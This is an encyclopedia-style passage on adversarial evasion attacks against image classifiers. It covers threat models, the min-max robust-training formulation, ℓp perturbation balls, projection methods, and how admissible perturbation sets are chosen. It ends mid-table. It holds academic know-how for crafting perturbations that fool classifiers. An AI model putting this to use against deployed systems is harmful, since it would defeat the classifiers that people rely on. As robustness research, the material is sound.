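# Admissible Perturbation Sets and the Worst-Case Adversary in Adversarial Attacks

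## What an adversarial attack is and how it came to be written as a search

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a trained machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong output. In the best-known case, the attacker shifts the brightness of many pixels in a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph "dog" now labels it "ostrich". Spammers do something similar when they add innocent words to an email, as do malware writers when they pad a program with code that never runs.

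In each of these cases, the attacker may make only some changes and prefers some outcomes to others. The attack is a search through the permitted changes for one that leads to a good outcome for the attacker. Researchers first wrote this search as a mathematical problem in 2004, for spam filters. The form most researchers now use dates from 2017.

### A classifier with four pixels

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. Suppose a small classifier takes a two-by-two greyscale image, where each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Its task is to tell whether the left or right column is brighter on average. Suppose the image $x$ has 0.6 at top left, 0.5 at top right, 0.7 at bottom left and 0.4 at bottom right. The left column is brighter, so the true label $y$ is "left".

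A typical classifier computes a raw score for every class, the logit, written $z_j$ for class $j$. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. Suppose that training produced these two formulas:

$$z_{\text{left}} = 8 \cdot \text{top left} + 2 \cdot \text{bottom left}, \qquad z_{\text{right}} = 8 \cdot \text{top right} + 4 \cdot \text{bottom right}$$

On $x$ the formulas give 6.2 for "left" and 5.6 for "right", so the prediction is correct. However, they weight the top row too heavily for the task. Real networks have similar flaws that are far harder to identify.

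A loss function turns the model's output and the true label into a number that is larger when the output is worse. The usual choice, cross-entropy, converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, then takes minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability. Here "left" has probability 0.65 and the loss is 0.44. Training adjusts the model's parameters, here 8, 2, 8 and 4, to make the average loss over many examples small.

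An attacker changes the pixels and leaves the parameters fixed. To choose the changes, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel brightens while the others stay fixed. In the example, the rates are −2.8 for top left, +2.8 for top right, −0.7 for bottom left and +1.4 for bottom right. Darkening the left column and brightening the right one therefore raises the loss, and changing a pixel in the top row raises it more than changing one in the bottom row by the same amount.

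The perturbation, $\delta$, is the list of changes to the pixels, and the model receives $x + \delta$. A norm measures the size of a perturbation as one number. One common norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and another is the Euclidean length of the whole list.

The attacker may now move each pixel by at most 0.05, and moves each in the direction given by the gradient. The new image has 0.55 at top left, 0.55 at top right, 0.65 at bottom left and 0.45 at bottom right. The left column is still brighter on average, at 0.60 against 0.50, so the true label has not changed. But the logits are now 5.7 for "left" and 6.2 for "right", so the prediction is wrong, and the loss has risen to 0.97.

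There are sixteen ways to move all four pixels up or down by exactly 0.05, and only three of them change the prediction, so random noise of the same size would usually not have changed it. An attacker can try all sixteen patterns here, but a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has $2^{784}$ of them, a number with 237 digits, which is too many to try.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

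The attacks described so far happen after training. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they occur. In a poisoning attack, the adversary tampers with the training data or the model's parameters so that the finished model is faulty. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters only the inputs to a finished model. "Adversarial attack" here means evasion. The two call for different defences. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that hardening a model against small changes to its inputs may do nothing about a backdoor planted in the training set, and that cleaning the training set gives no guarantee about nearby inputs.

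Whether a model withstands an attack depends on the attacker, so an evaluation starts from a threat model, a description of the assumed adversary. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities (the actions it is allowed to take).

The main distinction between attack goals is whether the attacker seeks any wrong output (an untargeted attack) or one chosen in advance (a targeted attack). Given a picture of a dog, an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any label other than "dog", while a targeted attack might require the label "ostrich". *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, instead uses "targeted" in an older security sense, to mean aimed at a particular user or set of samples, and calls the error itself "specific" or "generic".

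The allowed actions depend on the application. A spammer can change only so many words before the message stops making sense, and malicious code has to remain malicious after the attacker disguises it. Changes to images must by convention be small, because a large change could turn the image into a picture of something else.

An attacker may know everything about the model or very little. In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the model's parameters and gradients, and so can compute the four rates in the example directly. With query access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. If the outputs include a score for every class, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. The attack is harder if the outputs give only the predicted class. Dong and colleagues also assume a limit on the number of queries. An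 attacker can also attack a substitute model and hope that the same perturbation fools the real target.

Biggio and Roli think that attacks by query require some knowledge, although some papers describe them as needing none. Anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly what kind of pictures it learned from. An attacker who does not know what kind of features a malware detector examines may make only changes that have no effect on it.

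Most real attackers don't have white-box access, but evaluators assume it because, as NIST explains, they want to test a system against worst-case adversaries. An attacker's knowledge affects how hard it is to find a successful perturbation, but not which perturbations succeed. The same three patterns fool the four-pixel classifier whether or not the attacker has seen the weights. With the weights, an attacker can find one of them by a short calculation. An attacker who sees only the predicted class and tries patterns blindly may need fourteen queries.

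### From spam filters to a min-max problem

Biggio and Roli trace research on adversarial attacks to work on spam in 2004. Many papers date the field to 2014, when work on fooling image networks began to attract wide attention, but Biggio and Roli call this a misconception. Early naive Bayes spam filters worked well until spammers learned to insert words typical of legitimate mail and to break up suspicious words with punctuation. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modeled this contest as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary, and worked out the Adversary's best move.

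A naive Bayes filter takes each feature of an email and computes the logarithm of how much more likely that feature is in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds up these values and marks the email as spam if the total passes a threshold. Dalvi and colleagues assigned a cost to every possible change to every feature and looked for the lowest-cost combination of changes that brings the total below the threshold, which they called the minimum cost camouflage. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, but they gave a method that can approximate the exact answer as closely as desired. The Adversary then compares the cost with the gain from getting through and leaves the email alone if the cost is higher, since a spammer has no use for a message too garbled to sell anything.

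Their Adversary knew every parameter of the filter. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to attack it. The distinction between white-box and query access goes back to this disagreement.

These early results concerned linear classifiers, in which each feature adds its own fixed contribution, as each pixel does in the example above. For a time it was possible to hope that more complicated models would hold up better. In 2013 two groups independently removed much of the ground for that hope, both by using gradients. One result appears in Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that dates from 2013 and went online in 2017. Its classifier computes a single score $g(x)$, positive for malicious inputs and negative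 for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious sample $x^0$ and looks for

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x}\; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two samples. In words, the attacker wants the input that looks most legitimate to the classifier among those within a fixed distance of the original. One might expect the attacker to settle for any score just below zero. Biggio and colleagues argue against this, because the defender could undo such an attack by moving the threshold slightly. Their method follows the gradient of $g$ downhill and works on any classifier for which that gradient exists, including neural networks. They also warned that the descent can stop at a point that is not the best one available, and may not even be a successful one.

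The other result came from Christian Szegedy and co-authors, who worked on deep networks for image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the perturbation with the smallest Euclidean norm that would make the network predict a class they had chosen. The perturbations they found were too small for people to see. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) reproduces one of the images, a dog that the network AlexNet classified as an ostrich.

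Szegedy and co-authors fixed the outcome and minimised the change, much as Dalvi and colleagues had done with prices, whereas Biggio and colleagues fixed the largest permitted change and optimised the outcome. Both versions of the search remain in use, and Dong and colleagues include both in their benchmark. Most statements about robustness are now based on the second, probably because it separates what the attacker may do from what the attacker achieves.

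Attacks and defences were appearing quickly, and a defence that stopped the known attacks often failed against the next one. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) proposed treating defence as a problem in robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that looks for decisions that hold up under the worst case within a stated range of uncertainty. The proposed procedure alternates between perturbing the training examples to raise the loss and adjusting the network to lower it.

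Two years later Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea the form in which most people now meet it. Their complaint about earlier work was that it offered no clear guarantee. Nobody could be certain that a given attack had found the most damaging input, or that a given defence ruled out any well-defined class of attacks. So they began with the guarantee. For each data point $x$ they introduced a set of allowed perturbations, written $S(x)$ here, which formalises what the adversary can do. Training should then solve

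$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\, \max_{\delta \in S(x)} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $L$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and labels drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Mądry and colleagues traced formulas of this type to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose papers of 1939 and 1945 developed the idea of judging a decision by its largest possible risk.

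The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss, given a fixed model and input. The outer minimisation is robust training, which searches for parameters that keep this highest loss small on average. The defender chooses $\theta$ first, and the adversary then picks a separate $\delta$ for every input. If the highest loss for an input is small, the loss is small for every perturbation in the set, including those that no existing attack would find.

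When someone attacks a finished model, $\theta$ is constant, so the attacker solves only the inner problem, $\max_{\delta \in S(x)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$, with a separate search for each input.

### Three questions

That expression leaves much to whoever uses it, including which changes to allow. Mądry and colleagues wanted $S(x)$ to capture which images look alike to people. They limited the change to each pixel because others had already studied that limit, and they left better notions of similarity to future research. A guarantee for one set of perturbations may not hold for perturbations outside it.

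It also does not settle what counts as success. Cross-entropy is convenient because it has a gradient, but an attacker who wants a wrong answer needs the prediction to change. In the four-pixel example, the loss can rise from 0.44 to almost 0.69 while the prediction stays "left". A targeted attacker, who wants a particular wrong answer, needs a different objective.

The symbol "max" describes a search that always finds the best perturbation in the set, but Dong and colleagues note that the problems of interest usually can't be solved exactly. Actual attacks are programs that run for a limited time and return the best perturbation they found. When such a program fails, Zhao observes, the model may be robust, or the search may have missed a perturbation that works.

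## How the set of admissible perturbations is defined

The attacker's search has a definite answer only once the set of allowed perturbations $S(x)$ is specified. For images, $S(x)$ usually starts as a norm ball, the set of all perturbations up to a certain size. Some of these are then excluded because brightness has a minimum and a maximum, and an image file can store only certain values in between.

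### One set for each input

Formally, $S$ is a function from inputs to sets of perturbations. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, build each set from a threat function $d(x, \delta)$, which scores a perturbation at a given input, and a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$S(x) = \{\delta : d(x, \delta) \le \varepsilon\}$$

If the threat function is a norm of $\delta$, it does not depend on $x$, and every image has the same set. In general, the set depends on the input. A pixel that is already black cannot get darker, so an attacker has different options in a night scene and a snow scene. The threat function can also depend on $x$. Muthukumar and colleagues propose one that measures how far $\delta$ moves $x$ towards training images with other labels, so the same $\delta$ can score low at one image and high at another.

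Some papers define a set of perturbed images instead. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) write $\Delta(x)$ for the valid images within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Subtracting $x$ from each image gives $S(x)$, so the attacker has the same options under either definition. Subtraction isn't meaningful for text, so only the set of perturbed inputs can be used there.

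### Four norm balls

For a perturbation with $d$ entries and any $p \ge 1$, the $\ell_p$ norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

As $p$ grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and in the limit the norm is the size of that entry, $\|\delta\|_\infty$. The symbol $\|\delta\|_0$ stands for the number of nonzero entries. This is not strictly a norm, since doubling a perturbation does not double the count, but researchers treat it as one.

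| Ball | Condition | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | number of nonzero $\delta_i \le k$ | change up to $k$ entries by any amount |
| $\ell_1$ | $\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert \le \varepsilon$ | divide a fixed total change among the entries |
| $\ell_2$ | $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon$ | make many small changes or a few larger ones, within a fixed Euclidean length |
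| $\ell_\infty$ | $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert \le \varepsilon$ | change every entry at once, each by up to $\varepsilon$ |

For the four-pixel classifier, the best attack depends on the choice of ball. On the original image, the logit for "left" leads by 0.6. Darkening the top left pixel or brightening the top right one reduces the lead by 8 per unit of brightness, and changing the bottom pixels can reduce it by 2 and 4. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker changes all four pixels by the full budget, and any budget above $0.6/22 \approx 0.027$ is enough. With an $\ell_1$ budget, the best attack puts the whole budget into one top pixel and needs just over $0.6/8 = 0.075$. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the best attack changes each pixel in proportion to its effect and needs about 0.049. With an $\ell_0$ budget, changing one pixel is enough.

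For an image with two pixels, the $\ell_\infty$ ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, the $\ell_2$ ball is a disc, and the $\ell_1$ ball is a square standing on one corner. The $\ell_0$ ball with $k=1$ consists of the two axes. The corners of the $\ell_\infty$ square are perturbations that change both pixels by $\varepsilon$, while the corners of the $\ell_1$ square change only one pixel. For the same $\varepsilon$, the $\ell_1$ ball lies inside the $\ell_2$ ball, which lies inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball.

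Colour images have three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so an $\ell_0$ budget has to specify whether it counts pixels or individual colour values. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) counts a pixel once if any of its three values changes. An earlier attack counted each colour value separately. A budget of 10 allows up to 30 changed values under the first convention and 10 under the second.

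### Valid brightness values and image files

The perturbed image has to remain an image. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) expresses this by intersecting the region of allowed inputs around $x$ with the set of all valid inputs. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, each entry of the perturbation must satisfy $-x_i \le \delta_i \le 1 - x_i$. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the two conditions merge into one interval per entry:

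$$\max(-\varepsilon, -x_i) \;\le\; \delta_i \;\le\; \min(\varepsilon,\, 1 - x_i)$$

A pixel at 0.98 with a budget of 0.05 can therefore fall by 0.05 but rise by only 0.02.

The effect of the brightness range depends on the ball. A typical $\ell_\infty$ budget is a few hundredths, so the range affects only pixels that are nearly black or nearly white. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, show that the effect is much larger for $\ell_1$, where a common budget is 12. At each corner of that ball, a single value changes by 12, but the range allows a change of at most 1, so it excludes every corner. If the loss is linear in the perturbation, the best $\ell_1$ perturbation would change only one value without the range, but Croce and Hein calculate that with the range it changes about 25 values on average for an image with random brightness values.

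Ordinary image files impose a further limit, because they store each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. On the scale from 0 to 1, the steps are $1/255$ apart. The complete set for real files is

$$S(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,\;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d,\;\; 255\,(x+\delta) \in \mathbb{Z}^d\}$$

where $\mathbb{Z}$ is the set of whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner observed that earlier work had largely ignored the last condition. They also ignored it while searching, then rounded each value to the nearest step. Rounding can ruin an attack, since a change of 0.4 of a step rounds to nothing. When that happened, they repaired the attack by changing one pixel value at a time, and this never failed. With a budget of 0.1, about 25 steps, rounding rarely affects the success of a simple gradient attack. But much smaller changes can also work. In one extreme case, Carlini and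 Wagner fooled a classifier of large photographs by changing only the last binary digit of each value, which is a change of at most one step.

Rounding can also take a perturbation outside the ball. A budget of 0.05 equals 12.75 steps of $1/255$, so a value that moves by the full budget may round to 13 steps, which exceeds the budget. An $\ell_\infty$ budget that is a whole number of steps, such as $8/255$, avoids this. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) recommends measuring the distance between the whole-number images.

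### The usual budgets for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a standard test for robustness. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 3,072 values. Croce and Hein give the usual perturbation budgets as $8/255$ for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$.

Even a black or white value can move by $8/255$ in one direction. For every image, the $\ell_\infty$ set therefore contains perturbations that change all 3,072 values by the full budget. Their Euclidean length is

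$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74$$

which is more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. On the other hand, an attacker with the $\ell_2$ budget may change a single value by 0.4, or 102 steps. This perturbation has Euclidean length 0.4, so it belongs to the $\ell_2$ set, but it is almost thirteen times too large for the $\ell_\infty$ set. Neither set contains the other.

The $\ell_1$ set partly overlaps with the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ sets, but neither contains it or is contained in it. It includes the change of 0.4 to one value, which the $\ell_\infty$ set excludes, and a change of about 0.5 to each of 24 values, which the $\ell_2$ set excludes because its Euclidean length is about 2.4. It excludes the full $\ell_\infty$ perturbation, whose absolute values add up to 96, and an $\ell_2$ perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over the image, whose absolute values add up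 to 28.

These differences matter for real models. Croce and Hein tested a classifier that other researchers had trained to withstand $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. It classified 88.7% of unmodified test images correctly, but only 4.9% under their strongest set of $\ell_1$ attacks.

### Projection

Many attacks change the image in small steps, and a step can lead out of the set. The attack then needs a way back. Projection replaces a perturbation $w$ outside the set by the nearest one inside it, where "nearest" refers to Euclidean distance whichever norm defines the ball:

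$$\Pi_{S(x)}(w) = \arg\min_{\delta \in S(x)} \|w - \delta\|_2$$

Attacks usually project onto the ball and the brightness range, and deal with rounding afterwards. One shortcut is to bring $w$ into the ball first and then clip it, moving each out-of-range value to the nearest end of the range. Suppose an image has two pixels, at 0.9 and 0.5, and a step produces $w = (0.8, 0.6)$. The first pixel can rise by only 0.1 and the second by 0.5. The table compares the shortcut with the true projection for a budget of one pixel in the $\ell_0$ case and 0.5 in the others.

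| Ball | Into the ball, then clip | Nearest allowed perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | (0.1, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| $\ell_1$ | (0.1, 0.15) | (0.1, 0.4) |
| $\ell_2$ | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.49) |
| $\ell_\infty$ | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.5) |

The shortcut is exact for $\ell_\infty$. Both conditions limit each value separately, so clipping each value to its own interval gives the nearest allowed perturbation. Liang and colleagues prove that the order of the two steps makes no difference.

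For $\ell_2$, rescaling $w$ to length $\varepsilon$ brings it into the ball, which here gives (0.4, 0.3). Clipping then reduces the first entry to 0.1. Clipping never makes an entry larger, so the result stays in the ball, but here its length is 0.32, which leaves part of the budget unused. The nearest allowed perturbation uses the rest on the second pixel. To find it, one divides $w$ by a smaller factor before clipping, chosen so that the clipped result has length exactly $\varepsilon$. Here that factor is about 1.22, compared with 2 for full rescaling. Liang and colleagues found that clipping first and rescaling second, which here gives (0.098, 0.490), usually comes much closer to the true projection. AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks, uses this order.

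Projection onto the $\ell_1$ ball reduces every entry by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the total fits the budget. Here that amount is 0.45, which gives (0.35, 0.15). Clipping to the allowed range then leaves a total of only 0.25. If the projection accounts for the range from the start, reducing each entry by 0.2 is enough. Croce and Hein show that this exact projection takes essentially no longer to compute than projection onto the $\ell_1$ ball alone. Two earlier attacks had projected onto the ball and then clipped, which tends to return perturbations well inside the ball and makes parts of the set hard to reach. In almost every case Croce and Hein tested, the exact projection made the attack stronger.

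For $\ell_0$, keeping the largest entry of $w$ selects the first pixel, whose value can barely change. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) first clips every pixel to its allowed range, ignoring the limit on how many pixels may change. The attack can then keep the pixels whose allowed changes bring the result closest to $w$. In the example, it keeps the second pixel. *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives exact solutions for the $\ell_0$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ balls with the brightness range included.

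### Larger sets, unions and the zero perturbation

Some facts about the worst case hold for any model and any loss. If $S(x)$ is part of a larger set $S'(x)$, then

$$\max_{\delta \in S(x)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S'(x)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

because the best perturbation in the smaller set is still available in the larger one. A guarantee for the larger set therefore covers the smaller, and an attack that succeeds in the smaller set also counts in the larger. On CIFAR-10, the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $8/255$ lies inside the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1.74 and contains the $\ell_2$ ball of radius $8/255$, about 0.03. So a guarantee for the usual $\ell_\infty$ set does imply one for $\ell_2$, but with a budget far below the usual 0.5.

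Leaving out the condition that pixel values be whole numbers makes the admissible set larger. A proof that a model is robust over this larger set also holds for real image files, but an attack found in it may fail once the image is saved, because saving rounds the pixel values.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every admissible perturbation. By the same argument, it cannot rise as $\varepsilon$ grows. But a model that is more robust than another at one budget may be less robust at a different one. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) plot robust accuracy against $\varepsilon$ and find that the curves of different models often cross. When they moved $\varepsilon$ away from the standard $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

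An attacker may also have a choice between two sets, such as the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ balls. The worst case over their union is the larger of the two separate worst cases:

$$\max_{\delta \in S_1(x) \cup S_2(x)} L = \max\left(\max_{\delta \in S_1(x)} L,\; \max_{\delta \in S_2(x)} L\right)$$

For each input, the worst-case loss over a union of perturbation sets is the largest of the worst-case losses over the individual sets. Wang and colleagues use this to train against several kinds of perturbation, taking the most damaging kind for each example. Averages over inputs do not combine this way. Suppose 30 of 100 images are vulnerable to some $\ell_\infty$ perturbation and 30 to some $\ell_2$ perturbation. Robust accuracy is then 70% for each set. For the union, it is 70% if the same 30 images are vulnerable to both and 40% if the two groups do not overlap.

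The set should also contain the zero perturbation, which leaves the input unchanged. The worst-case loss is then at least the ordinary loss, and robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. As Muthukumar and colleagues note, if the model already misclassifies $x$, zero is an adversarial perturbation. Every norm ball contains zero, but other sets may not. If the attacker had to rotate each image by exactly five degrees, a model that did better on rotated images would have higher robust accuracy than ordinary accuracy.

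### Rotations, patches and shared perturbations

A small shift or rotation can change pixel values enormously. If an image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel turns nearly every black pixel white and every white pixel black. It is easier to define such sets by the transformation than by the size of $\delta$. Let $T_\varphi$ be a transformation with parameters $\varphi$, such as an angle, and let $\Phi$ be the allowed parameters. Then

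$$S(x) = \{T_\varphi(x) - x : \varphi \in \Phi\}$$

This set depends heavily on $x$. For a uniformly grey image, the set contains only the zero perturbation if the transformation fills any gaps at the edges with the same grey.

*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj et al., 2019) allows rotations of up to $\pi/24$ (7.5 degrees) and shifts of up to 3.2 pixels. It also uses flows, in which each pixel takes its value from a point up to 1.6 pixels away. A rotation has one parameter and a shift has two, but a flow has two for every pixel.

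Jordan and colleagues also apply transformations one after another, for example a flow followed by additive noise. They define the threat model as a function from sets of images to sets of images, so that the output of one stage can be the input of the next. In a union, by contrast, the attacker has to choose one kind of change. If each stage allows the attacker to leave the image unchanged, the combination contains the union and can contain more. They prove that if an image has both flat and high-contrast areas, noise and flow together can produce images that neither can produce alone. This is because a flow can make larger changes at an edge than limited noise can, but has little effect in a flat area, where neighbouring pixels are alike and noise can still alter them.

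A patch is a visible pattern that covers a small part of the image. Akhtar and colleagues point out that a limit on the norm of the perturbation does not describe such attacks well, since the pattern may be plainly visible. If $M$ is the region the patch covers, the set is

$$S_M(x) = \{\delta : \delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin M,\;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d\}$$

If the attacker may also choose the position, the full set is the union over all positions. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 784 places, so the worst case is the largest of the 784 worst cases for individual positions. All these perturbations belong to the $\ell_0$ ball of 25 pixels, but that ball also includes changes to scattered pixels, and there are roughly $10^{50}$ ways to choose 25 pixels out of 1,024. A guarantee for the $\ell_0$ ball would cover the patches, but the model would have to withstand far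 more perturbations.

So far the attacker has chosen a new perturbation for each input. A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ that the attacker adds to every input. This changes the order of the maximum and the average:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

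The left side is never larger, because an attacker who can choose a separate perturbation for each input can also choose the same one for all of them. Wang and colleagues replace the average with the stricter goal of finding one perturbation that fools the model on every image in a given group, and they judge it by the image on which it works worst.

If a pixel is black in one image and white in another, a shared perturbation cannot change it without pushing it outside the allowed brightness range in one of them. One solution is to add the same pattern to every image and clip the results, although the actual change then varies slightly from image to image.

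The admissible set can also be limited to perturbations in a chosen subspace, so the attacker can only combine a fixed list of patterns. This is more restrictive than a free choice for each input but less restrictive than a single shared perturbation. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, treat universal perturbations as the case with one pattern, though their definition still lets the attacker choose its strength and sign for each input. Restricting perturbations to a subspace cannot make the attacker stronger, but it may weaken the attacker only modestly. Their analysis of a linear classifier on normally distributed data implies that, for inputs with 10,000 values and a typical length of 100, an $\ell_2$ budget of 10 within a random 100-dimensional subspace lets the attacker change roughly 68% of the positive predictions. With the same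 budget and no subspace restriction, the attacker could change nearly all of them.

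## Deciding which changes should count as admissible

A norm and a budget define an admissible set exactly, but they don't establish that it is the right set. Researchers want the set to contain only changes that preserve the true label, and they want it to describe what an attacker can do.

The first requirement is that an admissible change must not alter the image's true class. Nobody has labelled the perturbed image, so researchers score an attack by comparing the model's answer with the label $y$ of the original. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes the norm ball as a way of passing labels on to nearby points. Researchers choose $\varepsilon$ small enough that every image in the ball should still belong to the original class.

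A norm ball can include perturbations that should not be admissible, such as one that turns a 3 into a 5, and exclude changes that should be, such as a crop that no viewer would mind.

### Perturbations that change the object

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for perturbations that change what people see but leave the model's prediction unchanged. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits for which researchers allow large budgets, often 0.3 or 0.4 of the brightness range. For each of 100 test digits, their program found a digit of another class that was close to it after a small shift or rotation, and used that digit to alter the original within the budget. One of the team also altered digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results. With an $\ell_\infty$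 budget of 0.4, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

Another group had proved that its classifier kept at least 87% accuracy on MNIST under any $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of up to 0.4. As expected from the proof, this classifier gave the original label on 96% of the 100 automatic examples. The proof is correct, but the label it guarantees is wrong for many of these images. The classifier agreed with the human labellers on only 63% of the automatic examples and 12% of the handmade ones.

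Training for robustness made this problem worse. Among the automatically generated examples with a budget of 0.3 to which people gave a new label, an undefended network predicted the new label in 33% of cases, and a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for that budget predicted it in none. The sample is small, but every robust model in the comparison did worse than the undefended one. Jacobsen (2019) had reported the same pattern a year earlier in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*.

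In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that even the usual CIFAR-10 budget of $8/255$, less than a tenth of 0.4, sometimes allows changes after which an image's original label no longer fits. AutoAttack fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the perturbed versions. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. Some showed no clear object, but in 39% of the 727, most of the human raters made the same wrong choice as the model. Without the invalid images, the model's accuracy under attack rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

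The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from only three raters, all from the research team. The raters also made mistakes on the unmodified photographs, which are tiny, so the attack may not account for all 727. But each rater's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the perturbed versions, so the attack clearly removed or changed something people rely on.

### Harmless changes outside the ball

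In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) show that a norm ball leaves out changes people would accept. Their example is shifting an image by one pixel, which for most images is a large change in any $\ell_p$ norm. They also attacked an MNIST classifier from Mądry and colleagues that had withstood many attacks within its $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. They changed the background without limit, except for the pixels around the digit, and left the digit itself alone. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits were still easy to read. A cruder attack, which drew a straight line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six queries to cause an error.

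A larger budget would not solve the problem. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a ball large enough to include these background changes would also include images of other digits. Tramèr and colleagues generalize the argument. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that gives $x$ a different true label. If some harmless perturbation is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, any ball that includes it also includes a perturbation that changes the label, and a ball with radius below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ excludes both.

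The ideal set could be defined with a better distance, under which every image with the same label as $x$ is closer to $x$ than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Given the distance and one labelled example of each class, one could classify any new image correctly by finding the nearest example, and would not need the classifier under test.

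### What counts as an error when the true label can change

If the set may contain label-changing perturbations, the word "error" needs a more careful definition. Let $h(x)$ be the model's prediction, $c(x)$ the true label and $x'$ the perturbed input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use:

- **Prediction change:** $h(x') \ne h(x)$, so the model's answer differs from its earlier answer.
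- **Corrupted instance:** $h(x') \ne c(x)$, so the answer differs from the true label of the original.
- **Error region:** $h(x') \ne c(x')$, so the answer is wrong for the input that the model received.

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) proposes a stricter definition, under which a perturbation is adversarial only if the model classifies $x$ correctly, the true label is the same at $x'$, and the model misclassifies $x'$.

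The four-pixel classifier, which must predict which column is brighter on average, shows how these definitions differ. For the original image (0.6, 0.5; 0.7, 0.4), both the true label and the prediction were "left". The table shows three perturbed versions, all within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3.

| Top row; bottom row | True label | Prediction | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Suggala and colleagues |
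|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.55; 0.65, 0.45 | left | right | error | error | error | error |
| 0.45, 0.65; 0.55, 0.55 | right | right | error | error | no error | no error |
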